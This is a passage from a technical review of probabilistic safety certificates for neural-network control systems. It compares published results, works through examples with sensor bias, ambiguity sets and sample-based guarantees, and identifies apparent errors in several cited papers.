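| Unlimited time, lower, k = 2 | 1,876 | 1,524 | 219 | 314 |
| Unlimited time, upper | 2,892 | 2,283 | 895 | 1,127 |
| Unlimited time, upper, k = 2 | 2,275 | 1,492 | 651 | 840 |
| T steps, linear lower | 3,128 | 2,016 | 396 | 776 |
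| T steps, exponential lower | 3,359 | 2,218 | 430 | 825 |
| T steps, linear upper | 3,278 | 2,077 | 341 | 894 |
| T steps, exponential upper | 3,509 | 2,272 | 502 | 1,185 |

Zhi and colleagues explain that systems with more state variables generally take longer because validation becomes harder. Yet Tora, with four variables, was faster than B1, with two, for every kind of certificate. The size of the state space, the grid spacing and the number of training rounds can evidently affect the time taken more than the number of variables does.

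For the unlimited-time bounds, 2-inductive certificates took 25 percent less time in total, with savings of 19 to 47 percent in individual cases, but the resulting bounds were looser. For almost-sure safety, the saving was larger, at about 41 percent. These savings are surprising because a full check with k = 2 has to follow the system for an extra step. The weaker conditions may need fewer rounds of training. If the program checks only one step, as printed, that would also save time, but it would make the comparison unfair.

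Zhi and colleagues also trained certificates with and without the loss term that uses simulations. They report that the term improved lower bounds by 47.5 percent on average and upper bounds by 31.7 percent, although their introduction gives 47.5 percent as the maximum. They do not define the percentages. Raising a lower bound from 0.40 to 0.59 would be a relative improvement of 47.5 percent, but a gain of only 19 percentage points. The lower bounds rest on a sound theorem, but no function can meet the printed conditions of the theorem behind the upper bounds. The term plausibly still helps, because nothing else in the loss rewards a tight bound.

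Over T steps, the exponential upper bounds were always tighter than the linear ones. With the corrected linear formula, however, the linear bound can be tighter, as in the running example with r = 1.5 and T = 100.

### Reward martingales

An earlier paper from the same group also studies noise in the observed state, but bounds a different quantity. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales*, bound the total reward a controller collects before the system reaches a terminal state. For an upper bound, they look for a function h that is at least K at terminal states and satisfies

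reward in this step + E[h(next)] ≤ h(s)

at all others. The reward collected so far plus h(s_t) is then a supermartingale. If the system stops after a finite number of steps on average and h changes by a bounded amount per step, the expected total reward is at most h(s0) − K. Reversing the inequality gives a lower bound.

If each step before the system enters Su gives a reward of 1, the total reward is the number of steps until failure. In the two-state chain that fails with probability 0.2 per step, let h be 5 in the safe state and 0 in the unsafe one. Then 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5, so both inequalities hold, and the expected number of steps is exactly 5.

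An upper bound on this expected reward also gives an upper bound on the safety probability, by Markov's inequality, as in Xue's linear bound over T steps. A lower bound is much less informative about safety. For example, a system that fails at once in half of all runs and lasts 1,000 steps in the others survives about 500 steps on average, but has only a one-half chance of surviving even ten steps.

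The experiments cover CartPole, B1, MountainCar and B2; the last two have two state variables each. The noise is uniform or Gaussian. In the plotted results, the certified bounds enclose the means of 200 simulated episodes per starting state. The method also bounds the probability that the total reward lies far outside the expected range, and these bounds enclose the simulated frequencies, averaged over 200 starting states.

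The uniform noise has radius 0.2 for CartPole and 0.5 for B1, far larger than the radii of 0.01 and 0.1 at which UniQQ certified the same tasks as almost surely safe. Expected reward can be bounded even for a controller that often fails, so the larger radii don't make reward martingales the stronger method.

Some of the controllers divide the state space into cells and apply one fixed action in each, so the average of h over the noise is a finite sum. If the observed state falls in a cell for "left" with probability 0.3 and in one for "right" with probability 0.7, the average is 0.3 times the value of h after a push to the left plus 0.7 times its value after a push to the right. Using this exact sum reduced the total time by up to 35 percent compared with interval bounds for ordinary controllers. With ordinary controllers and uniform noise, computing the upper and lower bounds took 1,427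 and 1,658 for CartPole and 647 and 1,225 for B1, presumably in seconds.

The grid test in this paper replaces the reward at each step with the largest possible reward, or with the smallest for a lower bound. An upper bound that passes the test is therefore at least the largest reward times the expected number of steps. This does not loosen the bound if every step earns the same reward, but it makes tight bounds impossible if rewards vary a lot. For CartPole, with τ = 0.02 in four dimensions, neighbouring grid values can be at most 0.01 apart, so a box with sides of length 1 contains 100 million grid states. Validation took 409 to 918 seconds, so either the state space was small or the program tested fewer states than the theory requires.

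### Experiments with noise in the motion

In *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022) study neural networks that predict a system's next state, including the effect of its controller, and add Gaussian noise to the prediction. They divide the safe set into regions and bound the network by linear functions in each. The certificate is a degree-4 polynomial. The guarantee covers the learned model, which may differ from the physical system.

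For a pendulum model with one hidden layer, the certified safety probability was 0.995 after about five seconds of computation. With 480 regions, it fell from 0.919 for two hidden layers to 0.788 for three and 0.124 for five. At least part of this decline comes from loose bounds, because using 1,920 regions raised the five-layer figure to 0.492. A CartPole model with one hidden layer reached 0.599 after 3.7 hours. The certified probability was zero for a wheeled robot with five state variables and 0.088 for a two-link pendulum with six.

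These probabilities appear to cover just one step. The linear bound over N steps is 1 − (η + βN), where η is the certificate's limit on S0 and β is its allowed rise per step. For CartPole β is 0.385, so the bound would be at most 0.23 for two steps and below zero for three. The reported 0.599 is therefore possible only with N = 1, unless the column headed β already includes the factor N. Mazouz and colleagues also compute corrections to the controller, which intervene only where the certificate rises too much. These reduce β to 0.000001 in all the tests with linear bounds, and in most of them the certified probability reaches the target of 0.95. At that β, 1,000 steps would lower the bound by only 0.001.

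*Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti, 2022) compares neural certificates, which have three hidden layers of 128 neurons, with polynomial ones on the same systems. For a linear system with two state variables, the neural certificate gave a lower bound of 0.999969 on the probability of safety, and the best polynomial gave 0.999761. For a polynomial system with two variables, the bounds were 0.991664 and 0.681383. For a simple car model with three variables, the neural certificate gave 0.870272, while the polynomial method found no certificate. The neural method took a few hours per system, whereas the polynomial method took minutes for the linear one. The bounds apply to the worst starting state, whereas UniQQ's figures are averages.

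The safety results depend on what happens when noise throws the system out of the modelled state space. Mathiesen and colleagues freeze the system there and set B to 0, which treats leaving as safe, although their definition of safety counts it as a failure. If a system jumps out of the state space with probability one half in its first step, without landing in the unsafe set, then setting B = 0 at every safe state meets all the conditions and wrongly certifies the system as safe with probability 1. Requiring B to be at least 1 outside the state space fixes this. The correction will be small if the unsafe set surrounds the safe one and is wide compared with the noise.

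In 2025 Cao, Wang and colleagues tried using neural certificates to bound the probability of safely reaching a target in four systems, each with two state variables. For two systems, the neural search found no certificate within ten rounds, although polynomial certificates existed. For a third, which is linear, polynomial certificates proved a probability of at least 0.8 in under a second, while successful neural searches took 14 to 65 seconds. The fourth system has a linear controller rather than a neural network, and it contains a sine, which rules out their polynomial method. Neural certificates proved a probability of at least 0.6 for this system in 47 to 183 seconds.

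One of their conditions requires a function that never rises on average anywhere in the safe set, as does UniQQ's unlimited-time lower bound. The neural search for such a function failed in all eight runs on the last two systems, even though a polynomial satisfied the condition for the linear system. A grid test with a margin would be expected to cause this, because it fails at the function's lowest point. Conditions that exempt the target succeeded on the same systems. UniQQ's unlimited-time lower bounds are therefore puzzling, because UniQQ uses the same kind of grid test without that exemption.

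### Which results can be compared

The table sets some of these results side by side, along with the pendulum that Kong and colleagues certified in 2026.

| Study and system | State variables | Noise in | Guarantee | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhi and colleagues, B1, r = 0.1 | 2 | observed state | almost-sure safety | 17 minutes |
| Zhi and colleagues, CartPole, r = 0.01 | 4 | observed state | almost-sure safety, k = 2 | 18 minutes |
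| Zhi and colleagues (2023), CartPole, r = 0.2 | 4 | observed state | upper and lower bounds on expected reward | 24 and 28 minutes |
| Mazouz and colleagues, pendulum model | 2 | motion | safe with probability 0.995, apparently for one step | 5 seconds |
| Mazouz and colleagues, CartPole model | 4 | motion | safe with probability 0.599, apparently for one step | 3.7 hours |
| Mathiesen and colleagues, car | 3 | motion | safe with probability 0.870 over a fixed number of steps | a few hours |
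| Cao, Wang and colleagues, system with a sine | 2 | motion | reaches the target safely with probability 0.6 | 47 to 183 seconds |
| Kong and colleagues, pendulum | 2 | motion | reaches the goal safely with probability 0.95 | 7 minutes |

The probabilities in different rows can't be used to rank the methods, because they measure different properties of different systems. Even the three CartPole rows have little in common. Mazouz and colleagues require the pole to stay within 12 degrees of upright and add noise to a learned model of the motion. The other two studies add noise to the controller's observations, and their noise radii differ by a factor of 20.

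Comparisons within a study are more informative than comparisons between studies. Mathiesen and colleagues tested neural and polynomial certificates on the same systems and got better bounds from the neural ones, though the run times were longer. Cao, Wang and colleagues found polynomials faster and more reliable wherever polynomials could be used. The first study used networks with 128 neurons per layer and checked candidate certificates with local linear bounds. The second used at most eight neurons per layer and checked candidates with Lipschitz constants on a grid. Either difference could explain why the neural certificates did so much better in the first study.

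## Guarantees when the noise or the dynamics are not known exactly

The probability bounds in the earlier sections hold only for the stated noise distribution μ and dynamics f, and only if each error in the observed state is independent of the errors before it. Errors in real sensors are often not independent. For instance, a compass mounted at a slight angle is off by the same amount in every reading.

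### A sensor with a fixed bias

In the running example with r = 1.5, let δ be a single uniform draw from [−1.5, 1.5] that stays the same at every step. From s0 = 0, the state after t steps is −δ(1 − 2^(−t)), which tends to −δ. The system enters Su exactly when |δ| > 1, so it stays safe forever with probability 2/3. If the noise is instead drawn independently at each step from the same distribution, this probability is zero.

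The last column of the table repeats the best lower bounds proved for independent noise, which came from the certificate built from φ.

| Steps | Safety probability, independent noise | Safety probability, fixed bias | Lower bound proved for independent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.965 | 0.762 | 0.934 |
| 5 | 0.922 | 0.688 | 0.893 |
| 10 | 0.825 | 0.667 | 0.798 |
| 100 | 0.111 | 0.667 | 0.104 |

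At first, a fixed sensor bias is more dangerous than independent noise because its errors never cancel. From about 20 steps on, it is safer, because a small bias remains harmless indefinitely while independent noise eventually produces a series of harmful errors. The proved bounds for three, five and ten steps are too high for a sensor with a fixed bias.

The difference is much larger with r = 1.01, where the chance of failure within 100 steps is below two in a million for independent noise and about 1 percent for a fixed bias. One reading from each of many sensors would show the same spread of errors in both cases.

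### Where the proof needs independence

The supermartingale proof needs a bound on the expected next value of B given the past, but the transition condition only bounds the average of that value over μ. The conditional expectation and this average are equal if δ is independent of the past.

If the bias δ is fixed, it can be inferred from past states. After one step from 0 the state is s1 = −0.5δ, so the next state is certain to be 1.5s1. If s1 = 0.6, then s² rises from 0.36 to 0.81, whereas averaging over μ gives an expected next value of s² of 0.2775, which would be a decrease.

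The worst-case certificate does not have this problem, because its proof covers every sequence of values in W, including constant ones. For r = 0.8, the certificate |s| − 0.9 therefore also proves safety with a biased sensor. For r = 1.5 there is no worst-case certificate, so a useful guarantee requires an assumption about how the noise behaves.

### Certificates for a set of noise distributions

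Some certificates depend on only a few properties of μ. In the running example, the expected next value of s² depends only on the mean and variance of δ. The lower bound of 53.6 percent for three steps at r = 1.5 therefore holds for any noise that, given the past, has mean zero and variance at most 0.75, even if its distribution changes from step to step.

Sharper certificates depend on more details of the noise distribution. Suppose δ is 1.5 or −1.5 with probability 1/6 each and zero otherwise. This noise has the same mean, variance and range as the uniform noise, but the probability of staying safe for three steps is 90.7 percent, so the bound of 93.4 percent from φ does not hold.

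A more general approach requires the transition condition to hold for every distribution in an ambiguity set around an estimate of μ. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications*, define this set by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. They search for a controller and a certificate that work whichever distribution from the set an opponent picks at each step. A data-driven method that Schön, Zhong and Soudjani published in 2024 imposes the certificate conditions on a set of possible transition probabilities, according to *Data-Driven Safety Verification using Barrier Certificates and Matrix Zonotopes* (2025).

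If the true distribution is within distance w of μ, the expected next value of B changes by at most w times the Lipschitz constant of B(next) as a function of δ. If the noise in the running example has radius 1.6 instead of 1.5, the distance is 0.05. From states outside Su, the next state lies within 1.3 of zero, so s² has slope at most 2.6 there, and moving δ moves the next state half as far. The allowance c must therefore grow by at most 2.6 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.065 per step, compared with an exact increase of 0.026.

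An ambiguity set is a poor way to cover a fixed bias. Once δ is known from the past, the distribution of the next error is a single point. A point at 1.5 is at distance 1.5 from the uniform distribution on [−1.5, 1.5], and no distribution on that interval is further away. A set large enough for every possible bias therefore contains every distribution on W, so the analysis is again a worst-case one.

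*Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions* (Ghanbarpour and Sankaranarayanan, 2025) combines random noise with an opponent in another way. At each step, v is drawn at random, then the opponent picks the next state from a set that depends on the present state and v. In one example, rain falls at random into a water tank while demand can take any value in a range. The worst case is the highest demand for the risk of running dry and the lowest demand for the risk of overflowing.

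They also use this model for noise whose mean or spread is uncertain. The resulting bounds can be pessimistic, because the opponent sees v before choosing. In the running example, let δ be v + m, where v is 1 or −1 with equal probability and m is an unknown mean between −0.1 and 0.1. From s = 0, the average distance from zero after one step is 0.5 for any fixed m. An opponent who sees v first can always make the distance 0.55 by choosing m = 0.1 when v is 1 and m = −0.1 when v is −1.

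Ghanbarpour and Sankaranarayanan simplify the computation by using concave barrier functions, for which one can replace the random input by its average. This suits a system whose unsafe states all lie on one side. It cannot help in the running example, because a concave function that is at least 1 at both −1 and 1 is also at least 1 everywhere in between.

### Treating an unknown constant as part of the state

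Abate distinguishes uncertainty that more information can reduce from randomness that observation cannot remove. A fixed bias is the first kind, because an engineer can measure it against a known position and subtract it. If the bias has not been measured, the certificate can still depend on its unknown value. Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, study random systems whose transition probabilities depend on unknown constants. They add these constants to the state as variables that never change, then apply the usual theorems to the enlarged system.

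For the biased sensor, the enlarged state is the pair (s, δ). Let B(s, δ) be 0 if |δ| < 1 and s lies between 0 and −δ, and 1 otherwise. B is 1 on Su. The next state is always the midpoint between s and −δ, so B stays at 0 once it is 0 and therefore never increases. For every bias with |δ| < 1, B starts at 0 when s0 = 0, so the system stays safe forever. If δ is uniform on [−1.5, 1.5], the average starting value of B is 1/3, and Ville's inequality gives a safety probability of at least 2/3, which is the exact probability. The certificate depends on δ, but the controller doesn't need to know it.

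Mallik and Žikelić's algorithm divides the possible values of the constants into a region where the requirement holds, a region where it fails, and a small undecided remainder. The guarantee applies to each value in a region, and they do not assume a distribution for the constants. They tested the algorithm on random walks with polynomial dynamics.

One of their printed safety examples is wrong. A random walk starts between 2 and 3 and should stay at or below 90. Each step adds an action between 0 and 0.6, an unknown constant between −0.25 and −0.125, and a uniform random amount between −0.75 and 0.25. The walk stops if it falls below 0. The certificate increases with the position and is supposed to prove a safety probability of at least 10 percent whatever the actions. But if the action is always 0.6, the walk moves up by 0.1 to 0.225 per step on average, so the expected value of the certificate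 rises. The walk passes 90 with probability above 99 percent in this case. The certificate is valid for any controller whose action never exceeds 0.375.

### Bounded errors in the dynamics

A certificate with slack can stay valid despite some error in the dynamics f. For r = 0.8, the worst-case certificate |s| − 0.9 has slack 0.05 and Lipschitz constant 1, so it remains valid if the true next state differs from the modelled one by up to 0.05. A grid check with τ = 0.01 uses half of this slack, leaving 0.025 for error in the dynamics.

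When a certificate relies on the expected value of B, an error of size e in the next state can raise that value by up to L_B·e per step, where L_B is the Lipschitz constant of B. If L_B is 10 and e is 0.001, the increase can reach 1 over 100 steps, and the certificate then gives no useful bound on the probability of failure.

Dawson, Qin and colleagues trained neural certificates for uncertain models in *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (2022) and demonstrated them in simulation, for example on a car following a path. Wang, Wu and Singh added a formal check in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates* (2026). The value of their certificate must fall by at least a fixed amount at each step until the system reaches its goal, even if the next state differs from the modelled one by up to a given distance. They trained controllers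 and certificates for a pendulum and for a docking task with four state variables, then used a solver to find the largest distance for which the conditions hold.

The evaluation also included simulations from 10,000 random starting states with adversarially chosen errors. A run succeeded if it reached the goal within 200 steps without entering the unsafe set.

| Training method | Pendulum: certified error | Pendulum: success at error 0.01 | Docking: certified error | Docking: success at error 0.05 |
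|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0015 | 39% | 0.0094 | 34% |
| Limit on the Lipschitz constant | 0.0084 | 70% | 0.0172 | 83% |
| Extra margin at sampled states | 0.0033 | 69% | 0.0156 | 86% |
| Training on harmful errors | 0.0078 | 89% | 0.0131 | 17% |

For the pendulum, limiting the Lipschitz constant raised the certified error to 5.6 times its original value (the abstract gives 4.6 times, which is the size of the increase). Training on harmful errors worked best for the pendulum, but in the docking task it did worse than standard training at an error of 0.05. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the small errors used in training. Random errors of 0.05 caused no failures with any method, although 0.05 is over 30 times the certified error of the standard pendulum controller.

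According to the paper's theorem, a certificate that falls by ε per step and has Lipschitz constant L tolerates any error below ε/L. In the experiments, the certificate is overwritten with fixed values on the goal and on the unsafe set. This creates jumps, so the certificate is no longer Lipschitz and the theorem does not apply. The certified errors in the table don't depend on the theorem, because the solver tested the decrease condition directly.

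Wang and colleagues leave errors in the observed state to future work, but their certificates cover small ones. An observation error shifts the next state by at most the size of the error times the product of two Lipschitz constants, that of the controller and that of the dynamics with respect to the action. This product is 0.5 in the running example and 1.5 with the steep controller π(y) = −3y.

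### Confidence and safety probability in certificates from data

If the noise distribution μ is unknown, one can build a certificate from samples of the noise. The result then involves two probabilities, one that the samples are unrepresentative and one that the system fails even when they are representative.

Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, assume that f is known. They search for a certificate with m adjustable coefficients that meets a worst-case condition at every state for each of M sampled noise values. The certificate must be linear in its coefficients, as a polynomial is and a neural network generally is not. If

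M ≥ (2/p)(ln(1/ν) + m),

then with confidence 1 − ν the system stays safe for T steps with probability at least (1 − p)^T, from every start in the region that the certificate covers. The table shows the result for m = 10 and T = 100.

| p | Confidence | Samples needed | Safety probability, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99% | 29,211 | 90.4% |
| 0.001 | 99.9999% | 47,632 | 90.4% |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 292,104 | 99.0% |

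Suppose 1,000 laboratories each draw their own 29,211 samples. On average, at most ten of them will obtain a certificate whose bound is false. For those ten, the true safety probability could be anything, and running the system again doesn't correct the certificate. Even with a valid certificate, the system may fail in up to 9.6 percent of runs. The average of at most ten is out of all 1,000 laboratories, including those that find no certificate, so if only 20 find one, half of those could be false.

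The method can cover a fixed sensor bias if it uses one sample from each of M different sensors. Repeated readings from one biased sensor don't help because they are all the same. Each sample's condition must hold at every state, and the sampling theorem limits to p the probability that a new sensor violates the condition at one or more states. If the new sensor satisfies it at every state, the system stays safe forever, so the probability of safety over unlimited time is at least 1 − p.

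Wu and colleagues also analyse two other methods, one of which uses certificates based on averages. For a general nonlinear system, the confidence in both methods applies to each state separately, and their guarantees cover only one step.

Two papers by Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues assume that neither f nor μ is known. Their methods sample states at random, observe many next states from each, and use a Lipschitz constant to cover the states in between. In *Data-Driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021), the temperature of a heated room starts at 17 to 18 degrees and must stay below 28 for three steps of five minutes. The method uses 1,018,779 states with 4,445 next states each and gives a safety probability of at least 90 percent with 99 percent confidence. In the underlying model, the heating raises the temperature by less than one degree in that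 time, so the room has practically no chance of reaching 28. Collecting these 4.5 billion transitions from a real room would take over 40,000 years, so the method needs a simulator.

The printed certificate also violates the condition that it be at most 1 on the initial set, since its value at 18 degrees is 1.405. Using 1.405 in the formula lowers the safety bound from 90 to 87.9 percent.

*Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) contains a similar test with three rooms. It derives a safety probability of at least 80 percent for three steps, again with 99 percent confidence, from six million states with 400 next states each. The calculation uses a Lipschitz constant of 1.5, estimated from data, but the printed certificate has a slope of about 4.7 where all three rooms are at 30 degrees. With 4.7, the test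 fails, and passing it would take about 19 times as many states. The stated confidence does not account for error in the estimated Lipschitz constant.

Wu and colleagues point out another gap in this line of work. Chebyshev's inequality limits the sampling error at one state, for one function chosen before sampling. But the optimizer chooses the certificate after seeing the samples, and the estimate has to be good at every sampled state. In the one-room test, the inequality allows a 0.5 percent chance of a large error at each state, which could mean about 5,000 bad estimates among the million states.

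### Physical machines and camera images

The certified results described so far concern mathematical models or simulators. None covers the whole control loop of a physical machine, from sensors through the neural controller to motors.

In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) explain that barrier guarantees carry over to real robots only if the model is accurate, and that wind or a payload can make a flying robot unsafe. Their safety controller learns the disturbance during operation, estimates how far its predictions may be off, and acts cautiously while this uncertainty is high. The guarantee is probabilistic and assumes that the dynamics and the trajectory are sufficiently smooth. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) tests a learned safety filter on a disturbed pendulum and a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables.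 The filter kept the robot safe under harmful disturbances while it walked, but this simulation result does not prove safety for every state.

In *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026) keep the system safe by switching to a certified backup controller in time, so they don't need to certify the main controller. They choose the switching time by sampling, with an extra margin in case the noise distribution is wrong. They applied this method to a racing car and a fighter jet, among other systems. All such methods need some stated limit on the uncertainty, because no controller is robust to unspecified uncertainty of arbitrary magnitude (see the survey *Physical AI*, 2026).

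For a controller that reads camera images, noise added to the state is a poor model of error. Glare may mislead the controller every time the machine reaches a certain position, and fog affects a whole run. If the distribution of the error depends only on the current state, the supermartingale proof still works, with the average at each state taken over that state's distribution. Weather or lighting that persists must be included in the state, like the fixed bias.

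A worst-case certificate requires only a limit on the error, but nobody can list all the images that a camera might produce. Testing can provide a statistical limit. Suppose that a camera replaces the sensor in the running example, and its error stays within 0.8 in all of 10,000 independent test images. With 95 percent confidence, larger errors then occur in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 images. Adding this probability over 100 steps gives at most a 3 percent chance of at least one larger error, even if the errors are correlated. Together with the worst-case certificate for r = 0.8, this gives a safety probability of at least 97 percent for 100 steps. This assumes that the images at each step are distributed like the test images. The assumption fails if the test images were collected in sunshine and the system runs in rain, and it can also fail if the controller is retrained and leads the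 system to different states.
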